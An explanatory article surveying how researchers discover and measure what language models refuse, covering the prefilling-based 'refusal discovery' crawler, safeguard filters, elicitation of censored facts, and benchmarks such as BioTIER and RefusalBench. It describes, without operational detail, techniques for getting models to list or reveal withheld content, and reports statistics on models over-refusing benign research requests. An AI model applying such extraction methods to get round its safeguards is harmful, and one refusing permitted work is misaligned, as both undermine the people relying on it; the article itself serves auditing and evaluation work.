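# Can jailbreaks extract everything a language model refuses to say?

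## What counts as the full set of refused content

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, then offer it to the public as a chatbot. A model that helps a student with chemistry could also help someone make a poison, so its developer sets it up to decline some requests. A refusal is a reply in which a model, or a filter around it, declines to give what the user asked for. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the answer anyway.

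Most accounts of jailbreaks describe getting one forbidden answer from one model. Extracting everything a model refuses to say about a subject is much harder, because it requires listing what the model refuses, obtaining all of it, and knowing when nothing is left. An attacker might want to do this, and so might an auditor testing the developer's protections. Whether either could succeed depends a lot on what "everything" means, and people use the word differently.

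### Where refusals come from

The oldest way to make a language model refuse requests is through training. After the model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it on requests it should decline, paired with replies that decline them. The model then also declines requests that resemble the examples, so the training data doesn't contain a complete list of what it refuses, and few outsiders see that data anyway. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to find both the refusals developers intended and those models picked up incidentally.

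*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built at Anthropic that sit outside the model. One language model reads the user's message. Another reads the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as it comes out, and cuts it off once its estimate of harm passes a threshold. The team wrote rules in ordinary language that list what to allow as well as what to block. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow high-school chemistry and block purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards then wrote example questions and answers to fit the rules, and the team trained the filters on those.

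Anthropic put a broader set of filters around Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. By default, the user then gets a notice and an answer from a weaker Claude model. Even if that answer is good, the exchange belongs among the refusals in any count of what Fable 5 withholds, because the filters protect Fable 5's own answer and the user did not get it.

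Account checks determine which filters a user faces. An organisation can apply to OpenAI for fuller answers on biology by giving a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). OpenAI also offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, where it acknowledges that the standard protections can get in the way of legitimate researchers.

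The training, filters and account checks are commonly called safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the others working as new jailbreaks appear.

When counting refusals, it matters which layer produced them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent models safe prompts that look sensitive. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Reading only the model's own words would have missed most of the refusals. Jordan also logged the filter's blocks separately because nothing said later in the conversation can reverse them.

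Jailbreaks differ in how much refused content they can extract. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, Anthropic scores breadth as one of four factors and gives zero to a technique that works on only one software vulnerability. A universal jailbreak, at the other extreme, is a single reusable method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject area. Sharma and colleagues require detailed answers to the vast majority of them, though each study sets its own threshold. Someone with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one for every few questions, which is slow if the list is long.

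### Topics, questions and answers

Suppose a company runs a chatbot whose only rule is never to explain how card tricks work. What is the full set of things it refuses?

The full set of refused content could be a set of topics, but the number of topics depends on how finely they are divided. If a model refuses to discuss card tricks, that could count as one topic or as dozens, such as false shuffles, marked decks and ways of steering a spectator towards a particular card. Rager and colleagues faced this problem because they define their task, refusal discovery, as finding the full set of topics a model won't discuss. Their search produces phrases, called terms, and a language model then groups similar terms into topics, so the number of refused topics depends partly on how coarse the grouping is. It also depends on the cut-off for counting a term as refused. Rager and colleagues had each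 model write six requests about a term and counted the term as refused if at least half of the attempts failed, so several requests about a "refused" term can still succeed.

The full set could instead be a set of questions. A question's topic is a weaker predictor of refusal than one might expect. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, and rewrote each as a request to explain the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases. Similarly, the card-trick chatbot might discuss the history of the false shuffle but refuse to explain how to do one.

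The full set of refused content could also be the set of withheld answers, meaning the information itself. Many questions lead to the same answer. "How did the magician find my card?" and "How can I always find a friend's card?" may have the same explanation, and a person who wants it needs it only once. An attacker mostly cares about the answers, but a tester can only send questions and hope they reach all the answers that matter.

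The set of questions is also the one with no natural limit. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used 300 requests across ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, plus two paraphrases of each, for a total of 900. Ten paraphrases of each would have made 3,300. Translations, follow-up questions and requests for more detail would multiply the number again.

The set also has no fixed boundary. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed a minute later. Jordan took refused requests, left out the plainly harmful ones, and sent the rest to six models four more times each. In 399 model-request pairs, the same wording drew at least one refusal and at least one reply that was not a refusal.

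Some replies are hard to classify as refusals or answers, even on a close reading. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into full, partial and no compliance based on the content they provide, because a model sometimes says it refuses and then answers, or says it will answer and then doesn't. Studies that classify such replies differently could report different refused sets for the same model.

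Evaluators usually fix a unit (topic, question or answer), write a finite list called a target set, and score attacks against it. For example, nobody can check whether an attack extracts everything a model refuses to say about card tricks, but an evaluator can ask 200 specific questions five times each and count a reply as an answer if it explains how the trick works. The AI Security Institute similarly advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, and for which kinds of attacker, before gathering evidence. The results apply only to the list, and whoever wrote it decided what to leave out.

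The tester also has to say which version of the system was tested, and when. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, open only to vetted organisations, and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the vetted version 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards are triggered. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately for this reason. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that scores on its test of how models handle biology requests change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards. A list of refusals that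 took a month to compile may therefore be out of date by the time it is finished.

### Refused content and hazardous content

The refused set is a poor guide to what is dangerous, because models refuse some harmless requests and answer some dangerous ones.

Developers block some harmless requests on purpose. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The filters are meant to stop everything in the two most dangerous categories, but they also stop a large fraction of the low-risk one and some plainly benign requests. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin was wider in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the filter's rules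 and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. It checked that the new filter would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content (work that could serve medicine or weapons). So most of the biology requests Fable 5 had been declining, at least by frequency, were ones Anthropic was willing to let it answer two months later.

Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. Tulu-3 is an open model with public safety training data, and Rager and colleagues list 36 topics that it learned to refuse. These topics include incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to share a dream.

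Models also answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that the models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in another 4%, with wide differences between models. The prompts cover 14 categories of harm, so an answer to one wouldn't necessarily help someone cause a catastrophe. Still, an attacker who extracted everything a model refuses to say would get a lot of harmless material and miss the harmful content that the model gives out freely. The percentage of refused content recovered therefore doesn't measure danger unless someone has identified which items are hazardous.

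### Measuring what an attack recovers

Three measures describe how much of a target set an attack has obtained, and each can change without the others. Coverage is the share of the listed questions that the attack gets answered. The detail score is the share of expected elements, listed in advance in a rubric, that an answer contains. Correctness is the share of the elements in the answer that are true.

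Suppose the target set for the card-trick chatbot has 200 forbidden questions, each with a rubric of ten elements, such as how to hold the deck and when to distract the audience. A jailbreak gets 150 of the questions answered, so coverage is 75%. Each answer contains five of its ten elements, so the detail score is 50%. Four of those five are right, so correctness is 80%.

In total the rubrics hold 2,000 elements. The attacker has 750 of them, and 600 are correct:

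0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.30

An attack that "works on 75% of questions" has thus recovered 30% of the withheld content correctly. The attacker also has 150 false elements and can't tell which they are without some knowledge of card magic.

The product also doesn't show how the recovered elements are spread across questions. An attack that got 60 questions answered completely and correctly, and the other 140 not at all, would also recover 600 elements and score 30%. For most purposes that is the worse leak, because people could perform all 60 tricks, whereas 150 half-explanations with an error in each might not yield one that works. These cases look the same in a study that reports only an average.

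Even without safeguards, a chatbot may not be able to supply all ten elements. Testers therefore often compare its detail score with that of an unguarded model, a version of the same or a similar model that has no safeguards. Developers can make one by training a model to be helpful and leaving out the training to avoid harm. If the unguarded chatbot gives eight of the ten elements, an answer with five has recovered 5/8, or about 63%, of what the unguarded chatbot supplied.

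This yardstick has its own weaknesses. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests without safeguards estimate the harm possible with unrestricted access, but only approximate the worst case, because testers can't be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do. Sharma and colleagues also had a model write their rubrics. A high score shows that an answer resembles what the rubric describes, so if the rubric is wrong about the trick, a wrong answer can earn full marks. Correctness needs a separate check, by an expert or against a reliable source.

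### Finding, unlocking and knowing what is missing

Extracting everything a model refuses to say requires finding the refused content and listing it in some unit, getting the model to produce it, and knowing what is still missing. A long list calls for a universal jailbreak or an automated system that tries many narrow ones.

Finding and unlocking refused content does little to show how much there is in total. An attacker with 600 correct elements about card tricks cannot tell from these whether the chatbot was withholding 2,000 or 20,000. An auditor with access to the unguarded model or the developer's list of forbidden topics can compare the results against that reference, but an outsider usually has neither.

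## Searching a model for the topics it refuses

The simplest way to find out which topics a model refuses is to ask it. In May 2025, Rager and colleagues named the task of finding these topics "refusal discovery" and compared asking with their own search method. For one model, they could check both methods against a true list of refused topics. They wanted a method that doesn't start from a list, because a fixed test can only find refusals that its makers thought of.

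### How the crawl works

The method is based on web crawlers, which explore the web by following links from page to page, but it explores terms instead of pages. The search starts from a single generic phrase, "a sensitive topic", and depends on prefilling, which lets the sender of a request also write the opening words of the model's reply. The model continues from that opening, and a suitable one leads it to list subjects it would normally avoid. The crawler keeps the first ten items of each list because longer lists tend to be repetitive.

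The crawler then removes duplicates. It translates Chinese terms into English and compares each new term with those it already has, using a numerical measure of how similar two phrases are in meaning. Rager and colleagues chose the similarity cut-off using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.

A model led into listing forbidden subjects may well name some that it discusses freely, so the crawler runs the six-request refusal test on each surviving term. It sends these requests without the prefilled opening, and a term that counts as refused becomes a possible starting point for a later round. Suppose the card-trick chatbot lists juggling and false shuffles, then answers the requests about juggling and refuses those about false shuffles. The crawler drops juggling, and a later round that starts from false shuffles might turn up false cuts and false deals.

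After the last round, a language model groups the refused terms into topics, and the raw terms need a lot of tidying. One term from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was translated into English as a refusal to give information about horses, but the Chinese original refers to Trojan horses, the malicious software. The raw list from a DeepSeek model includes Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine alongside "any possible problems".

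### Recall on a model with a known list

The team measured recall, the share of a known list that a search recovers, on Tulu-3-8B because its public safety data cover 36 refusal topics. The crawler could use up to 1,000 prompts. The team compared it with asking the model plain questions about its restrictions.

| Kind of topic | On the list | Found by asking | Found by the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
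| Harm (six categories, such as privacy and misinformation) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 30 |

The crawl thus had a recall of 83%, compared with 78% for asking. The paper's abstract gives the crawler's total as 31 topics, which implies a slightly higher recall. The 83% figure is probably right, since the body of the paper gives a recall of 0.83 and names six topics that both methods missed.

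Two topics out of 36 is a small difference, and asking reached its total with fewer prompts. Asking also found every topic related to harm, so an auditor who cared only about those wouldn't have needed a crawler, at least for this model. But the topics are very broad. Anyone could guess that a chatbot refuses some requests about "fraud" or "violence and physical harm", and an auditor who found all the harm topics would still know little about which requests the model refuses, or what it would have said if it hadn't refused.

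Both methods missed the same six topics. Four are things a user might do in conversation: express curiosity, ask for recommendations, share a challenge or describe a dream. The other two are questions nobody knows the answer to, and demands about style or length that the model can't meet. All six can come up in a conversation about any subject, so a search that moves from one subject to a related one is poorly suited to finding them. An early version of the crawler was even worse at this because it put each term into a stock question. That exposed refusals about fraud but not refusals of incomplete requests, so the team had the model write fuller requests instead.

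The 83% also covers only the refusals Tulu-3's developers set out to teach it. If the model learned others, they aren't on the list of 36, so finding them would not have raised the score.

### Models with no published list

Rager and colleagues then crawled four models whose refusal training is not public: Llama-3.3-70B, two reasoning models built from it, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. All four refused requests about much the same illegal activities, and they differed most on politics.

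One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Asking the model directly revealed its refusals about crime, but none of its politically censored topics. A model that has learned not to discuss a subject may also not disclose that it avoids it. The crawl found refusals on topics including Taiwan, protests, the Covid-19 pandemic and censorship itself. This is the best evidence that the crawler is worth the extra effort. It also means that the good result for asking on Tulu-3 doesn't carry over to other models, as the paper acknowledges.

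The other reasoning model was R1-1776, which the search company Perplexity made by retraining DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship. Perplexity had tested the model on a fixed set of questions and found no remaining censorship. Rager and colleagues crawled a version compressed to 8 bits, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. The compressed version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the uncompressed version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the compressed model, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The test questions may have been good, but Perplexity had put them to a different version of the model from the one its customers used.

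Without a complete list of refused topics, nobody can say what share of them these crawls found. An experiment on the R1-1776 model hints that the crawls were incomplete. The team tried five ways of getting the model to list topics. The best reached 16 of 17 topics but missed historical events in China, which other variants found. The 17 topics served only to compare the variants, so there may be topics that all five missed. A later section covers statistical methods for estimating how many remain unseen.

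The test for each term is also noisy. With six requests and a cut-off of one half, a single reply can decide whether a term counts as refused. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, shows how misleading small samples can be. The paper measured how much more often models refused questions sensitive to the Chinese government than matched questions about other countries. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the gap was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind, but only 9 with 32. Several other large gaps also shrank to almost nothing. Frank compared whole models, while the crawler tests single terms, so the error rates won't be the same, but a term that narrowly passes or fails the crawler's test is worth rechecking.

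Even a correct verdict on a term doesn't show which questions about it the model will still answer, and the crawl has no step for extracting the refused answers. The crawl also doesn't show whether a developer intended a refusal. Rager and colleagues say finding out would require access to the training data.

### Losing the control over the reply

The crawl as published needs prefilling, which Anthropic offered in its API in 2025 but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. An older page of Anthropic's documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends prefilling for ordinary purposes such as getting replies in a fixed format.

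Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, no longer supports prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The software company Agno had to adapt its product, and in its April 2026 changelog it describes the restriction as covering Claude 4.6 and later models. Anthropic also retired Claude Haiku 3.5, the one proprietary model in the study, from its own interface on 19 February. The model was still available through Amazon and Google then, and researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access.

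The crawl still works on open models, because people who run a model on their own computers control all of the text it reads. On the newest commercial models, an auditor would need another way to start the list. Rager and colleagues expect their framework to work with other jailbreaks but left that to future work.

Separately trained filters are a further problem for this kind of search. The crawler finds new terms through the model's own associations with forbidden subjects, so it may miss topics that only a separate filter blocks. The six test requests would run into such a filter, but only for terms the crawler had already found. Since May 2026, Anthropic's documentation has described a field in refused responses that can contain a category, either "cyber" or "bio", and a written explanation. These two categories are very broad, but the label shows auditors which rule to investigate.

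### Other ways to look

Studies since the crawler have mostly used other methods. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked a fixed list of topics over time instead of trying to discover topics. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. Every two weeks, their system asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat passages from Wikipedia pages on these topics and recorded the refusals.

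Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. The system also detected changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. A single crawl could not have detected either change. However, the system can't find refusals outside its 421 topics, and a model that declines to repeat an encyclopedia passage might still answer a question about the subject.

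Disagreement between models can also point to refusals that nobody has listed. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used machine-generated scenarios and examined those on which models' responses differed most. On chemistry, OpenAI's models were more likely to refuse flatly. On biology, Claude 4 Opus refused much more than the others, which the paper attributes to the filters that Sharma and colleagues describe. This approach misses anything that every model refuses, which probably includes the most dangerous material.

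*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internals of two models to find differences without starting from a list of topics. One difference it examines is an internal feature tied to refusing requests on copyright grounds. Comparisons like this don't depend on a model's answers in conversation, but they require access to its internals, and refusals that both models share would be hard to spot.

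Models' own judgments are a poor guide to their refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) had models label political requests as mobilising or not. Three models together labelled 618 requests as not mobilising but refused 127 of them (20.6%). Asking these models where they draw the line would have missed those refusals.

### Refusals that have no topic

The six Tulu-3 topics that both methods missed are part of a wider range of refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sort refusals into eleven types. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two come from the limits of what a model can do, and cover unsupported requests and requests that treat it as a person. Two more cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last is the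 mistaken refusal of a harmless request.

Joad and colleagues found that different types of refusal leave different traces in the activity inside three open models, and that the safety types resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. When they suppressed the trace linked to safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups about ability and missing information.

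The leftover refusals hardly matter to someone trying to extract withheld content. A model that declines to describe its dreams has no dreams to reveal, and a request with a missing detail has no answer until the user supplies it. An auditor who puts all refusals in one list will therefore overstate how much the model is withholding. By the same reasoning, an attacker would have lost nothing through the crawler's misses on Tulu-3.

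The wording of a refusal is an unreliable clue to its type. Li and colleagues classified the reasons models gave for refusing harmful requests: a lack of ability, a company rule, the wrongness of the request, or no reason. Most of the 16 models relied mainly on ethical reasons. A reader can't tell from an ethical objection which rule applied or how far it extends.

### Withholding without refusing

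A model can also hold information back while appearing to answer. If someone asks the chatbot how a famous card trick works, it might describe the magician's career and the audience's reaction but leave out the marked deck. The crawler's test could easily count that as an answer.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call this soft censorship and an outright refusal hard censorship. They divide hard censorship by the form it takes. An error message, or the same stock text in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter, while a newly worded refusal suggests the model's training.

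They then examined 156,486 descriptions of political figures, written by 14 models in up to six languages. The models refused in 3.3% of cases. To find omissions, a separate model checked each description against lists of human rights, development goals and international crimes, noting which of these the description said the person had advanced or harmed. If enough of the models mentioned something, such as accusations of genocide against Stalin, its absence from another model's description counted as an omission. Because this method treats agreement among models as the truth, it misses omissions that most of them share.

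The models generally censored either by refusing or by omitting information, and rarely did both. A search for refusals can therefore miss censorship, because a model that rarely refuses may omit information instead. Both kinds of censorship mostly affected subjects domestic to the model's maker. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that, across 145 political questions, Chinese models refused more often than foreign ones and gave shorter, less accurate answers. These gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions.

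Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen models show how a refusal count can change when a developer's approach shifts. On 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B (2024) refused one and Qwen3-8B (2025) refused four. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. Over the same period, the slant of the answers rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00, on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The sample is tiny and a single AI judge gave the scores, so the rise in slant may not mean much. The drop to zero refusals matters more, because a search for refusals would have found none in the models with the most slanted answers.

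Researchers can partly fix this by changing what they count as a refusal. *Refusal Steering* (2025) instructs its AI judge to include propaganda and the denial of well-documented events. Under that rule, many of the Qwen3.5 answers would count as refusals. The crawler could use a judge like this without changing its search, but refusal rates from the two kinds of judge would not be comparable.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) count individual facts rather than topics in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects censored in China, kept the ones a Qwen model answered least accurately, and tested on 90 of them. To build a reference list, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, each question 20 times. They split its answers into separate facts, kept those that came up at least three times,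 and had another model verify them, which left more than 1,500 facts. They then checked whether a censored model's reply stated, omitted or contradicted each fact, and pooled ten replies per question to see how much came out over repeated asking.

This comes much closer to measuring withheld answers than a list of topics does. However, it can't count a fact as withheld if GPT-4.1-mini didn't know it or rarely mentioned it. The censored models sometimes stated the true facts unprompted, which shows that they knew them. Several methods of drawing out this knowledge increased the number of true statements, but none eliminated all the false ones.

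## Refusal rates on fixed sets of questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with rules for scoring the replies. It starts from a list of things a model ought to refuse, whereas Rager and colleagues' crawl looks for whatever a model does refuse. Experts divide a subject into categories and write questions for each. Testers then send every question to the model, usually several times, and report the refusal rate, the share of attempts that end in a refusal.

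A refusal rate, like any result on a target set, covers only the questions in that set. Suppose the card-trick chatbot refuses 90% of a tester's questions, but the tester forgot to ask about tricks that need a hidden assistant. The rate would be 90% whether the chatbot refused or answered every question about those tricks.

### A list of dangerous biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how SecureBio built its list for biology, starting with three risk sets. The first covers the information most useful for causing a catastrophe, which they think models should withhold from everyone except specially vetted safety testers. The second covers research that could be misused but that verified scientists have good reasons to ask about. The third covers harmless questions that models should always answer, including ordinary biology and questions close to dangerous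 topics, such as the history and diplomacy of biological weapons.

The team divided the two dangerous sets into 29 themes and the harmless set into 24. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and the team included a prompt only if reviewers agreed on it over three rounds. The team then used language models to rate features of the approved prompts, such as how detailed or practical each one was, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill gaps in coverage. The finished collection has 398 prompts that a public model should refuse (249 from the first set and 149 from the second) and 144 that it should answer.

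The gap check compares the prompts with the themes, but no similar check exists for the themes, which rest on the judgment of SecureBio and the outside experts it consulted. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts can disagree about what counts as dangerous, and they expect to revise the themes as new risks appear. The prompts are also spread unevenly, with as few as five for some dangerous themes and 32 for another.

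Each model received each prompt ten times. If the company's filter stopped the reply, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise three language models voted on whether the reply contained the specific thing the prompt asked for. Replies with only general background counted as refusals, while answers that were partial, mistaken or accompanied by warnings still counted. The scores are therefore an upper limit on how much useful information a model gives.

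### What 52 models refused

The team tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest of the dangerous prompts, at 5.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, at 96.4%. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, and most of OpenAI's larger recent models refused between 65% and 80%. The developer didn't reliably predict the refusal rate, since Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. The 52 models don't include Claude Fable 5, which launched with a much broader biology filter.

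None of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) refused as many as half of the dangerous prompts. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in ability, so it sees limited practical use in the strictest safeguards while permissive open models are available.

Only 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts (2.5%) drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts, and only 4 did in all ten. By the seven-of-ten standard, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. For nearly all of these prompts, then, someone could get some kind of answer without a jailbreak by picking the right model. The answer might be poor, since the most permissive models tend to be older or less capable and BioTIER doesn't grade quality.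 Marshall and colleagues retested four leading closed models in July. Together, the four answered only around 60% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the others hadn't.

The averages also hide a gap in one theme, which SecureBio keeps anonymous for safety reasons. In that theme, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six. Because the 12 prompts make up only 3% of the dangerous list, a model could answer all of them and still refuse 97% of the list. Developers may have overlooked the theme, which would be a mistake, or they may have considered it and decided that it isn't dangerous. The refusal data can't distinguish between these explanations.

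Models failed to refuse dangerous requests (under-refusal) much more often than they refused harmless ones (over-refusal). Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but the two lowest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76.3% and 78.7%. Of the 33 harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 mostly refused, 23 were in themes close to the line between harmless and dangerous. SecureBio takes this as a sign that over-refusal comes from misjudging borderline cases. That seems mostly right, but the other ten were about ordinary subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology, which a model that drew the line well would answer.

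Developers have started to report BioTIER scores themselves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, the second-highest rate of the 13 models in its comparison. On SecureBio's panel, that score would have put it behind the eight leading Claude models and many others, so a ranking means little unless readers know which models were compared.

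### Why the refusal rate misranks models

A model can get a perfect score on dangerous questions by refusing everything. BioTIER includes harmless prompts to catch this, but they differ from the dangerous ones in subject, length and style, so a model could be reacting to any of these. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these differences.

They wrote 47 protein-design tasks and made three versions of each. A task might be to design a new protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version, the target is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from a microbe that laboratories must handle under strict containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated microbes. The rest of the prompt stays nearly the same, so a difference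 in refusals should reflect the target. The team gave the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each.

On identical prompts, the rate of strict refusals, meaning replies that declined or dodged the task, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Ranking models by this rate would make Kimi K2.6 look safest, even though it refused benign prompts almost as often (91.5%) as dual-use ones (95.3%).

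Weidener and colleagues measure this with a statistic called Youden's J. It is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses:

J = (refusal rate on dual-use prompts) − (refusal rate on benign prompts)

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The table gives the figures for seven of the models, along with their results on a separate check discussed below.

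| Model | All prompts refused | Benign | Dual-use | J | Refused on 15-prompt check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
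| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best J of all 19 models, although six of them refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than its predecessors and did worse, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt and the extra refusals nearly all fell on benign ones.

J depends on someone's judgment of what counts as dangerous. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench are research tasks, and a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so a refusal may be the right call or another over-refusal. The 15-prompt check avoids this ambiguity because its prompts ask for practical help with an openly harmful goal and have no medical or defensive purpose. Any well-designed model should refuse nearly all of them. Eight models refused at least 95% of attempts. Three (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2) refused 1 attempt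 in 75, so a careful reading of the research context can't explain their low scores on the main benchmark.

Using the 15 prompts for the dangerous side of the formula raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.13 to 0.92. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind RefusalBench, uses this second version for its online leaderboard, where an Nvidia model that refused 18% of the dual-use prompts ranks second. Both versions are reasonable, but the first measures whether a model grows more cautious as the target becomes more dangerous, while the second measures whether it recognises an obviously malicious request.

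Neither version captures replies that hedge but still help. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and nine of the 18 leading models showed a similar pattern. Weidener and colleagues haven't yet examined whether these answers contain anything useful to an attacker. A partial answer could be a near-complete method with a disclaimer, or a polite change of subject.

### Refusals that follow the wording

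BioTIER and RefusalBench both put the risk in the text of the question, whereas *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) hides it in attached data. It tests agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using software tools and files. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, many containing alarming words such as "pathogen". The other 46 are invented tasks with unremarkable text, and an agent can discover the hazard only by analysing the data.

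A card-trick version would pair a request to explain the history of marked decks with a request to tidy up an attached document that contains the method for a false shuffle. A chatbot that applied its rule correctly would answer the first and refuse the second.

Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and agent software instead refused the routine tasks more often than the tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (the correlation was 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to a shared reaction to the wording. General strictness could produce the same correlation, and they didn't reword the tasks to check. But strictness alone wouldn't explain why the harmless tasks were refused more often.

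Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, which act before the model processes any data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined a further 4%. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable rather than carry it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% before. This is a slight improvement, and the sample was small because the filters stopped so many runs.

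The routine set also shows that whether a refusal counts for or against a model depends on who writes the categories. One of its examples asks for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, work similar to antivenom development. Wintermute and colleagues treat refusing it as a hindrance to legitimate research. RefusalBench's rules put a very similar request about a bacterial toxin in the dual-use tier, where a refusal raises a model's J.

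### Taking the categories from criminal law

Specialists decided what was dangerous for all of these lists. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its list from the California Penal Code and the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws. It covers 76 types of crime, with 4 to 20 questions about each and 630 in total.

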